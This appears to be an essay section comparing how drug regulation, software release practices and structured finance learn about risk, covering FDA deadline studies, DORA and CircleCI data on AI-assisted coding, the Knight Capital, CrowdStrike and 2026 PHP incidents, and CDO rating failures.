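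The FDA said it couldn't reproduce Carpenter's numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, a senior official, Douglas Throckmorton, also objected that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's data the share was only 28 per cent, so the two sides apparently counted differently. The FDA added that it had recently allowed managers to miss a deadline if they needed to.

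Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* gives his corrected figures: 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines had serious problems, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but it reflects only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 had belonged in the second group, the rates would have been 11 and 7 per cent, a difference chance could easily explain. The result could therefore depend on how individual drugs and dates are classified.

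Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the analysis with 337 drugs in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They controlled for the disease each drug treated, the drug's priority status, the number of existing drugs for that disease and the company's experience. The odds of a boxed warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The standard errors imply ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for the first ratio and 1.5 to 32 for the second.

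The paper has stronger evidence that deadlines changed the timing of decisions. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, the approval rate among drugs still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

Carpenter and colleagues suspected that reviewers ran out of time for the last steps, such as writing the label and consulting outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. The FDA also consulted its expert committees less often after the deadlines began, although there was only weak evidence that it skipped them more often for drugs close to a deadline.

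In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). After correcting the data and including those variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Neither Nardinelli nor Carpenter was neutral, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also written the agency's published response in 2008, and Carpenter had a stake in his own finding.

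The difficulty of judging a drug is a likely confounder. Reviewers can approve an easy application early, while a worrying one takes them until the deadline. The worrying drug may have more problems later even if the deadline did no harm. A good test would compare drugs approved just before the deadline with only those approved after it, which were presumably at least as difficult but weren't rushed. The comparison of 15 per cent with 5 per cent is not such a test, because it groups the late approvals with the easy, early ones.

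Downing and colleagues (2017) later found a similar pattern in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, which followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety events (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05), according to Healio (2017). The study isn't a completely separate test because its years partly overlap with Carpenter's, and it has the same difficulty with hard cases. But it makes coding errors alone a less likely explanation for the original result.

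Downing's team also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. The easy cases probably finish first, so this doesn't show that quick reviews make drugs safer, but it is evidence against the simple view that speed itself is the problem. A weaker version of Carpenter's claim is probably true, that drugs approved just before a deadline have somewhat more safety problems later. Nobody has shown that the deadline causes them, and the true ratio may well be smaller than three to one.

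Even taken at face value, the corrected figures imply about nine extra drugs with serious problems over 13 years. Carpenter and colleagues accepted that the deadlines might still have done more good than harm.

### Warnings that come years later

Safety problems after approval are common whether or not the FDA approved the drug quickly. Of the 222 drugs in Downing's study, 32 per cent had a safety event during a median follow-up of 11.7 years. HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics* reports 123 events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 public safety notices and three withdrawals. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

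That is almost exactly the learning lag of the Comet. The comparison makes the drugs look better than they should, because a new label doesn't guarantee that doctors will change what they prescribe. Still, a warning doesn't prove that the FDA should have waited. If a drug helps most patients and a warning protects the few it would harm, the system has worked roughly as intended. Only three of the 222 drugs proved so dangerous that they had to leave the market.

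Congress tried to shorten the lag in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx. It gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes after approval, and told it to set up active monitoring of patient records. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports on a review of 560 drugs, which found that the law made no significant difference to the overall time before the first safety action, although some kinds of action came earlier. This may understate what the law achieved, because better monitoring finds problems sooner but also finds slow, subtle ones that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

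Under *accelerated approval*, the FDA allows a drug onto the market based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must later confirm that patients live longer or feel better. In Downing's study, drugs approved this way had 2.2 times as many safety events as other drugs (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.21). Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs, Associated With More Postmarket Safety* reports a similar finding, and no such link for the FDA's other fast routes. Drugs tested on fewer patients before approval generally didn't have more safety events.

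Many accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 such drugs from 2011 to 2020, and 69 per cent later had some safety action, at a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label, which Downing didn't count. There were only six new boxed warnings, four safety notices and two safety withdrawals, so at most 23 per cent of the drugs had an event of the kind Downing counted, compared with 32 per cent in Downing's study. The follow-up was shorter than Downing's, but these figures don't suggest that accelerated cancer drugs are unusually dangerous. Patients with a fatal cancer may also reasonably accept more risk.

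### Deaths from delay

After the 1962 law, new drugs often reached British patients years before American ones. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell documented this *drug lag* in the 1970s, and critics of the FDA have argued ever since that delaying approval also kills people. They often cite timolol, which the FDA approved in November 1981 for people who had survived a heart attack. The agency estimated the drug could save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year. On that estimate, timolol could have prevented roughly 600 to 800 deaths in each month of delay, assuming doctors would have given it to everyone who could benefit.

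Practolol, another heart drug of the same type, went on sale in Britain in 1970, and doctors discovered a few years later that it could damage patients' eyes and abdomens. American patients missed several years of the benefits of these drugs, but they also avoided the harm practolol caused.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues compared the benefits and harms of faster reviews in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008). They estimated that the faster reviews after 1992 were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life, so even the lowest estimate of the benefits would exceed the harm.

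The comparison supports faster review less strongly than it appears to, because the gains were converted from money, including company profits, rather than counted in patients who lived longer, and the harms leave out drugs that injured people but stayed on the market with a warning. But the estimate of harm was deliberately high. It blamed faster review for all the damage from the withdrawn drugs, much of which would have happened after a slower review too. On balance, the comparison still favours the deadlines, since patients got every useful drug months earlier, while any extra risk came from a small number of drugs.

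The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also argues that strict standards discourage companies from developing drugs at all. Some critics therefore want changes that go much further than deadlines. In 2012 Andrew von Eschenbach, who had run the FDA until 2009, proposed approving some drugs on evidence of safety alone and testing afterwards whether they worked (Gaffney 2012, *Former FDA Commissioner*). The case for this is much weaker. Trials miss rare harms, so a drug that looks safe may not be, and a patient has no reason to accept that risk for a drug that may do nothing. Carpenter's 2012 paper quotes an AIDS activist who had helped speed up approvals and came to regret it, because patients were getting toxic drugs without rigorous evidence that they worked.

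### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which aimed to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. Companies could submit parts of an application early, and a panel of senior officials discussed each case. The legal standard for approval stayed the same. By November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026).

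The programme was unpopular with many of the people who had to run it. In January, *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that FDA officials and drug companies were raising concerns. BioSpace's *FDA delays decision for Lilly's obesity pill orforglipron, other priority voucher awardees* reported that the agency extended four of the reviews that month. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*). On 12 November Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. The health department denies this, but McGovern notes that the agency has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May.

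The best-known voucher drug is Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill orforglipron, sold as Foundayo. The FDA approved it on 1 April 2026, 50 days after Lilly applied and 294 days before the normal deadline of 20 January 2027, according to ReachMD's *FDA Approves Oral GLP-1 Foundayo via Expedited Pathway* (2026).

When the FDA approved Eli Lilly's Foundayo (orforglipron), several questions about its safety were still open. In its approval letter, the agency required more data on heart attacks and strokes, liver injury, food staying too long in the stomach, and effects on breastfeeding women (Fierce Pharma, *FDA tells Eli Lilly to round up more safety info*). Lilly had to finish a large diabetes trial to answer some of these questions. It announced favourable results on 16 April, 15 days after the approval (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026), and published the details in September (*Lilly's oral GLP-1,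 Foundayo (orforglipron), demonstrated cardiovascular safety alongside sustained A1C reduction*, 2026).

Reviewers on the normal timetable would have had those results and the November 2026 eye warning before deciding. It isn't clear that either would have changed the decision. The heart results were reassuring, and the eye warning also applies to GLP-1 drugs that have been on the market for many years. So far there is no sign that approving orforglipron early hurt anyone, but the FDA took a risk that it could have reduced considerably by waiting two weeks.

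In *The New GLP-1 Drug Orforglipron (FOUNDAYO) for Weight Loss*, the campaign group Public Citizen advises patients not to take the pill for seven years, because too little is known about its long-term effects. An older study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that half of new boxed warnings appeared within seven years of a drug's introduction, so a patient who waits that long would know about roughly half of them before starting the drug. The advice is sensible for someone who has a good alternative, but it can't work for everybody, because the warnings appear only if other people take the drug in the meantime.

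It is too early to judge the other voucher approvals. The FDA granted all of them after June 2025, so none was close to 4.2 years old by late 2026. Some also concern drugs that doctors already knew well. Semaglutide, for example, had been on sale for years, and the voucher was for a higher dose. A group this small will never provide much evidence. Even if all 12 were new drugs, about four would have a safety event within ten years at the rate Downing found, or about seven if one-month reviews doubled that rate.

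## Whether frequent software changes make systems more reliable

A new drug typically goes four years before its first safety warning, whereas a fault in a website change may show up within minutes, and the company can usually undo the change. Many software engineers therefore think that changing a system more often makes it safer, which seems to contradict Downer's account of aviation.

### Why small, frequent changes can be safer

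Suppose a company's programmers make 100 changes in three months, and each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious fault. If the company releases all 100 together, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is faulty, in which case engineers have to search 100 changes for the cause. If the fault appears only when two changes interact, there are 4,950 pairs to consider. Releasing the changes one at a time produces the same number of faults on average, about one, but engineers can start by checking the latest change.

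Frequent releases shorten the time between making a mistake and learning about it, even if nobody writes better code. A programmer who hears about a mistake the same afternoon still remembers the work, whereas after three months other people may have built on the faulty code.

*Staged release* limits the harm a fault does before anyone finds it. According to ByteByteGo's *How Spotify Ships to 675 Million Users Every Week Without Breaking Things*, the music-streaming company gives a new version of its app to 1 per cent of users on a Tuesday, and to everyone on the Wednesday if nothing alarming has happened. With 675 million users, a fault that crashes one phone in 1,000 would affect about 6,750 people in the first stage, compared with 675,000 if everyone got the new version at once.

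Engineers can also end a failure before they understand it, by returning to the previous version of the software (*rollback*). BOAC did much the same when it grounded its Comets.

This doesn't really contradict Downer, because each software release is a small step from the one before. But Downer thinks airliners need years of service between steps, while Spotify waits a day. A day of use by millions of people is a lot of exposure, and software has most of what Collingridge wanted in a correctable technology. Still, a day is too short to reveal a fault that takes a week to appear, and a fault that affects one phone in a million would cause only about seven crashes in the first stage, which engineers could easily overlook.

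### Error budgets

Google's engineers popularised a rule for deciding how fast to release changes. A team sets a target for the share of time its service should work. The remaining time is the *error budget*, the amount of failure the team can accept. A target of 99.9 per cent over 30 days allows 43.2 minutes of failure. Once failures have used up those minutes, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until it is back within the budget.

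The table shows how different practices would use that budget if 5 per cent of releases failed. The numbers are invented:

| Releases in 30 days | Minutes to recover from each failure | Users affected | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | All | 60 minutes |
| 20 | 10 | All | 10 minutes |
| 200 | 10 | All | 100 minutes |
| 200 | 10 | 1% | 1 minute |

If nothing else changes, releasing software ten times as often causes ten times as much failure. Quick rollback and staged release can more than offset this increase, at least for faults that appear in the first stage. Each release might also be less likely to fail as the changes get smaller.

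An error budget makes the pace of change depend on how reliable the system has been, so nobody has to argue about whether a team is moving too fast. But it counts every minute of failure equally, which is reasonable for a music app and much less so for a system where a failure can quickly lose money or kill people.

### What the DORA surveys found

Most evidence on how often to release software comes from surveys of people who work with it. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim worked on an early survey in 2013, and their research group, DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. In a foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Kim recalls that releases once involved hundreds of error-prone manual steps and were so disruptive that companies dared to make them only once a year. The 2013 research found that software could be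 deployed several times a day, and that reliability seemed to require smaller and much more frequent deployments. By 2015 Amazon was making 136,000 deployments a day.

DORA now uses five measures. Three describe *throughput*: how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often a team deploys, and how long it takes to recover from a failed deployment. The other two describe *instability*: the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and the share that the team made only because of an incident.

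DORA counted recovery time as part of stability until 2024 and now counts it as part of speed, according to *DORA 2025* (Stephens 2025), an analysis from RedMonk, a research firm that has Google as a client. A team that DORA calls fast is therefore partly one that recovers from failures quickly. Stephens also reports that the share of deployments that fail never fitted well with the other measures. This weakens the older findings, because that share is DORA's closest equivalent to an accident rate.

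DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025 for that year's report. About 23 per cent said their software was released at least once a day, and 55 per cent said once a week or less. DORA sorted the respondents into seven groups by statistical similarity. The two best groups, each about 20 per cent of the sample, combined high throughput with low instability. DORA concluded that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth".

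The survey shows that teams can release often and still have stable systems, but not that a team with an unstable system would improve it by releasing more often. Another 15 per cent of respondents had stable systems and worked more slowly, and 11 per cent delivered regular updates to unstable ones. Good automated tests could make a team both faster and more reliable, in which case a team that sped up without them would be worse off. DORA also warns against speed without stability, but its example is a group (7 per cent of respondents) that it describes as delivering slowly.

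All of this evidence comes from people's reports about their own work. A failed deployment also counts the same whether it inconvenienced 1 per cent of users for five minutes or stopped a hospital's computers for a day.

In the 2025 survey, people who used AI more reported higher throughput and higher instability. Stephens notes that in 2024 more AI use was associated with lower throughput and lower stability, so teams seem to have learned to get work out faster with AI but not to prevent the extra failures. DORA tried to compare people with similar traits, workplaces and processes, but a survey like this can't rule out other explanations. For example, teams under pressure to deliver might both use more AI and make more mistakes.

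DORA found a similar pattern with internal platforms, the shared tools that a company's programmers use to test and release their work. Better platforms were associated with better performance and more instability. In a corrected passage, DORA suggests "a form of risk compensation", meaning that teams accept more failures because the platform lets them recover quickly and easily. This is sensible if the failures really do little harm, and it is how an error budget is supposed to work.

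### Whether safeguards kept up with AI-written code

DORA's survey describes the AI tools of mid-2025, and the use of AI to write code has grown sharply since then. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, recorded 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*). EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 per cent of the changes proposed for GitHub projects that month, up from 17 per cent in March.

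Much of the evidence about reliability comes from companies that sell programming tools and have an interest in finding problems their products solve. One is CircleCI, whose service automatically tests and deploys code. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026), published in February, covers more than 28 million automated runs on CircleCI from September 2025. Only 70.8 per cent of runs succeeded on the *main branch*, the version of the code from which a company makes its releases. This was the lowest rate in over five years. The typical team took 72 minutes to fix a failure, 13 per cent longer than the year before.

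Powell and Schmitt blame AI-generated code, but their figures don't separate it from code written by people. A failed run also often means that a test caught a fault before it reached users, so it is closer to a precursor than to an accident. Stricter tests could lower the success rate while making the software safer.

CircleCI also said that the top 5 per cent of teams had worked out how to release software at the speed of AI, citing a 26 per cent rise in their activity on the main branch. In a critical blog post, *More code, less delivery*, Bowley points out that these teams' automated runs averaged six seconds. That is hardly enough time to test anything substantial, so the group may consist largely of projects with trivial checks.

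The success rate then rose slightly in the second quarter, according to CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026). *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in October in the company's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), covered 22 million runs from August. It reported that success rates had recovered from their low, teams were fixing failures sooner, and each run included more checks.

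But many changes were now waiting for somebody to review and combine them. Since the first quarter, activity had grown by 40 per cent on the branches where programmers try things out, against 17 per cent on the main branch. Confident Commit explains the delay with Little's Law, which says that the average time a piece of work takes equals the amount of unfinished work divided by the rate at which people finish it. If a team has 20 changes in progress and finishes ten a week, each takes two weeks on average. If AI raises the number in progress to 40 but the team still finishes ten a week, each takes four. The programmers write faster but wait twice as long to learn whether a change works in use, so they lose part of the advantage of making small changes.

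Other sources describe the same bottleneck. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a survey by JetBrains, another seller of programming tools, found that AI-generated changes were putting pressure on reviewers. In a conference talk, *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, argued that engineering leaders must get past bottlenecks such as code review. If people can't read every change, automated tests and staged releases have to catch more of the faults.

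Programmers at Spotify more than doubled the number of code changes they merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). If the share of bad changes had stayed the same, the number of bad changes would also have more than doubled. Spotify would have had to cut that share by more than half to keep the number from rising.

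In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Spotify's head of technology, Singer, doesn't treat AI-assisted code as inherently worse. Singer explains that the company's ways of measuring and maintaining quality have to keep pace with how quickly it now builds things. This is the company's own account, but it is fairly frank about what went wrong.

An automated upgrade at Spotify passed every check and then failed in use, affecting listeners. By then the company had merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, the vast majority with no human involved, according to its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. After the failure, Spotify began to strengthen its checks, expand its ability to roll changes back, and schedule automated changes for the working hours of the team responsible for the software, when someone is there to notice a problem.

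On 24 June 2026 several small problems combined to delay new podcast episodes, which took hours to appear instead of the usual minutes. A routine batch of work competed with the episodes for computing power, a recent quality improvement had increased the power each episode needed, and a scheduling fault cut the system's output by about 10 per cent. This resembles a very mild form of Perrow's system accidents. Releasing each change separately might not have revealed the problem, because each did little harm alone.

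Singer also found that small losses of quality could build up while each release looked fine. If every weekly release made an app 0.5 per cent slower, the app would be about 30 per cent slower after a year, but no week-to-week comparison would look alarming. Engineers could catch this by also comparing each release with one from a year earlier.

The safeguards have therefore only partly caught up. CircleCI's figures suggest that teams got better at testing AI-written code within a few months, a much shorter lag than any in aviation or medicine, but they don't show whether users experienced fewer failures.

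### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Two failures show what can happen when a change takes effect everywhere at once. In late July 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, that server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old function on.

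Knight had copied the code to its servers over several days, but customers' orders began to use it all at once when the market opened on 1 August. The eighth server responded to 212 small orders by sending out millions more, because Knight had moved the code that stopped the old function. In about 45 minutes Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. It survived only because investors put in $400 million, and a competitor took it over the following year.

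Before trading started that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about an error, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers later made the problem worse by rolling back the new code on the seven servers that were working properly, which brought the old function back on those as well.

An error budget would have done little to help Knight, because the failure exceeded the 43.2 minutes that a 99.9 per cent target allows in a 30-day month by less than two minutes. The firm needed a limit on how much it could lose, such as an automatic stop once its trades exceeded a set value.

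The second failure involved CrowdStrike, a security company whose software detects attacks on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent a small update to Windows computers around the world. The update used 21 pieces of information, but CrowdStrike's program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it crashed, and Windows crashed with it. CrowdStrike had introduced the mismatch in February, but no earlier update had used the 21st piece.

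CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, together lost $5.4 billion. The failures were correlated, so a spare computer was no help if it had received the same update.

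If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of those computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have noticed within minutes. It already let customers delay new versions of the main program, but it sent updates of this kind to everyone immediately to protect them against the latest attacks. Afterwards, it introduced staged release for these updates too.

Withdrawing the update also didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Many couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction, so somebody had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike and its customers took about ten days to get 99 per cent of its Windows installations running again.

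Frequent change can make software more reliable if mistakes do little harm, show up quickly and are easy to reverse. A crash in a music app usually meets all three conditions. Knight's mistake lost it too much money, and it couldn't simply take back its trades. CrowdStrike's was visible at once but very hard to reverse. Other mistakes are hard to notice, such as one that slowly corrupts a company's records or gives strangers access to them. Going back to an earlier version of the program won't repair the records or take back what strangers have already read.

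### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Security flaws also involve attackers, who learn from the same information as the defenders. When programmers publish a fix, attackers can study it, work out what was wrong, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix yet. In aviation, by contrast, publishing the cause of a crash doesn't make the next crash more likely.

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on a large share of the world's web servers, released emergency fixes for two flaws. Either could let an attacker take control of a server without logging in. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

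PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since 2024, when outside experts audited the code. The audit lasted two months and covered only the most critical parts because money was short, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Greig reports that the developers couldn't agree on a fix. Some options might have broken existing websites, and others would have required changes to many programs that other people maintained. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so it seemed less urgent, and work on the fix stopped and restarted for months. In August 2026, a review by AI companies showed that both flaws were serious.

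The developers followed normal practice in planning to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready, but details of the flaws leaked a day early, according to Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Chainguard, a software supplier, had also sent out fixes before the agreed date. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports didn't hold up and that Chainguard was wrong to release the fixes early. But Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the official fixes, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

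Staged release works badly in this situation. If the developers had given the fix to 1 per cent of servers and waited a day, attackers would have had that day to study it while the other 99 per cent were unprotected. But releasing a fix to everyone at once risks a failure like CrowdStrike's, and the public leak left the developers little time for testing.

The fixes also had to reach everyone who used PHP. InfoQ reported that many people running websites spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had worked.

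Attackers exploited the flaws, but there were no signs of mass attacks by late October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related flaw that opened a similar route for attackers. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle that question, because the rush to install the fixes and take websites offline may have prevented them.

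The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, called the two-year delay "a structural failure" and asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for security work (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). More money would have paid for a wider audit and more engineers. But the developers already knew about one flaw and had several possible fixes, so they also needed someone with the authority to choose one.

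## Why financial innovation hid its risks until a crisis

Knight Capital knew within an hour that its new software had gone wrong, but a lender that makes a bad mortgage loan may not find out for years. In the early 2000s, while house prices were rising, banks developed new ways of packaging mortgages and rapidly increased their sales of the packages. When prices fell, investors lost hundreds of billions of dollars on securities that credit rating agencies had given their highest rating. The losses helped cause the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

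### Pooling and slicing loans

In *securitisation*, a bank pools many loans and sells investors the right to the borrowers' repayments. It usually divides this right into slices, or *tranches*. The junior slice bears the first losses and pays more interest in return. The senior slice loses nothing until losses have used up every slice below it. Agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch then rate each slice. Ratings of AAA, AA, A and BBB count as investment grade, and many pension funds may not buy slices rated BB or below.

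Coval, Jurek and Stafford use two loans in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) to explain how a slice of a loan pool can be safer than the loans in it. Each loan pays $1, or nothing if the borrower defaults, which happens 10 per cent of the time. A bank pools the loans and sells two slices that each promise $1. The junior slice fails if either borrower defaults, and the senior slice fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior slice fails 1 per cent of the time.

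That figure depends on the *default correlation*, which is 0 if the defaults are independent and 1 if the borrowers always default together. If each loan defaults with probability *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, both default with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*):

| Correlation | Senior slice fails | Junior slice fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
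| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two slices' chances of loss average 10 per cent in every row, because slicing moves losses around without removing any. A correlation of only 0.2 nearly triples the risk of the senior slice. Correlation also made the pump and its backup more likely to fail together.

Junior and middle slices are harder to sell than senior ones, so banks pooled them and sliced the new pool as well. A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) is a pool of bonds, or of slices from earlier pools, that a bank has divided into slices. Suppose a bank combines two junior slices from the example, each with a 19 per cent chance of failing. If they are independent, the senior slice of the new pool fails only 3.6 per cent of the time, which makes it look safer than an ordinary loan. But if the two junior slices always fail together, the new senior slice fails 19 per cent of the time, nearly twice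 as often as an ordinary loan.

### How small errors grow

Coval and colleagues also simulated a more realistic case, with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half their money after a default. The correlation between defaults was 0.2 within each pool and zero between pools. The junior slice of each pool covered the first 6 per cent of losses, a middle slice covered the next 6 per cent, and the senior slice covered the rest. They then pooled the 40 middle slices and divided the new pool in the same way. The middle slices had barely qualified for a BBB rating, yet 94 per cent of the new pool qualified for AAA.

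The table shows how the ratings change if the original estimates were wrong. It leaves out the plus and minus signs that agencies add to ratings:

| Slice | Original estimates | Default risk is 7.5% | Default risk is 10% | Correlation is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, original pool | AAA | AAA | A | A |
| Middle, original pool | BBB | B | CCC | BB |
| Senior, repackaged pool | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
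| Middle, repackaged pool | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | B |

If the default risk is 10 per cent instead of 5, the middle slices of the original pools lose roughly 9 per cent of their value on average. In the repackaged pool, a loss of that size wipes out the junior slice and half of the AAA-rated middle slice. The repackaged pool's senior slice, which seems much safer, drops from AAA to B if the default risk is 12.5 per cent.

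The main danger in this simulation comes from repackaging slices into new pools. Slicing a pool once is much less fragile. When the default risk doubles, the original pools' senior slices lose their AAA rating, but their expected payout falls by only 0.01 per cent.

Lenders could hardly have estimated the default risk this precisely, even from a very large number of loans. If *n* loans have a default correlation of *ρ*, they provide as much information about the average default rate as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent loans. At a correlation of 0.2, even a million loans provide no more information than five independent ones. Flights mostly succeed or fail independently, so a million of them provide a lot of evidence. Mortgages from the same few years all go through the same economy, and lenders can't learn how they perform in a recession until there is one. Rapid growth in lending therefore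 increases lenders' exposure without teaching them much about the risk.

### More securities than experience

Annual American lending through *subprime* mortgages, which go to people with poor credit records, rose from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. Subprime lending on this scale was new, so there was little data on how often these borrowers defaulted. Meanwhile, collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) that held other sliced securities rose from 2.6 per cent of securitisations in 1998 to 55 per cent in 2006.

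Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, identified 727 CDOs, worth $641 billion, of the kind at the centre of the crisis. Banks issued them between 1999 and 2007, almost two-thirds of them in the last two years, so most had a record of less than two years when the market collapsed.

Many of these CDOs also depended on the same mortgages. A bank could use a *credit default swap*, a contract that pays out if a bond fails, to expose a CDO to a bond the CDO didn't own, so several CDOs could take on the risk of the same bond. Cordell and colleagues found that about 5,500 BBB-rated subprime bonds appeared in the CDOs nearly 37,000 times, and that $64 billion of such bonds were used to create $140 billion of CDO assets.

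The rating agencies assumed that subprime bonds from different banks would not all fail together. That would have been reasonable if one bank's bonds had contained mortgages from California and another's from the Northeast. But the agencies gave better ratings to bonds with mortgages from many regions, so most banks mixed regions within each bond. Mixing regions protected a bond against a local fall in house prices, but it made the bonds more alike and left them all exposed to a national fall.

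In early 2007, forecasters generally expected losses of 3 to 5 per cent on subprime mortgages. Losses of 8 per cent, about twice the forecast, would typically make the BBB-rated bonds backed by these mortgages worthless, along with the CDOs built from those bonds. AAA-rated subprime bonds that had not been repackaged into CDOs could typically withstand losses of 23 per cent.

Cordell and colleagues estimated total write-downs on the 727 CDOs at $420 billion, or 65 per cent of the amount issued. About 71 per cent of those write-downs had happened by March 2011, so the total can't be far wrong. The most senior AAA slices lost 55 per cent on average, and the AAA slices just below them lost 80 per cent. CDOs issued in 2007 lost 84 per cent, compared with 20 to 29 per cent for those issued up to 2003.

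### The wrong lesson from good years

CDO managers tried to learn from losses. Early CDOs held a mixture of assets, including aircraft leases and loans on mobile homes. Many of these did badly in the recession of 2000–2001, while mortgages did well, so managers bought more mortgage-related securities. These made up 21 per cent of the earliest CDOs, but by 2006 CDOs consisted mostly of subprime bonds and slices of other CDOs. This response was reasonable given what had just happened, but it left the CDOs much more exposed to a fall in house prices.

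Mortgages had done well partly because house prices were rising. A borrower who couldn't keep up with payments could usually sell the house or take out a larger loan, so many bad loans never became defaults. Coval and colleagues argue that demand for the new securities also made borrowing cheaper, which pushed house prices up further. The growth of securitisation thus helped produce the low default rates that made it look safe. Aviation doesn't have this feedback, since selling more aircraft doesn't hide their faults.

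In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what its ratings of subprime securities depended on. According to the firm's chief executive, Fitch said that its model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years, and that the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent for an extended period.

Sometimes the data already showed the risk. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) studies a product that bets on the credit of large companies and increases its bets after a loss. Standard & Poor's gave the first one a AAA rating in 2006. Moody's gave its top rating to another in March 2007, and that one defaulted in November. The rating meant that, under Moody's model, the chance of a default within a year was less than 1 in 250,000.

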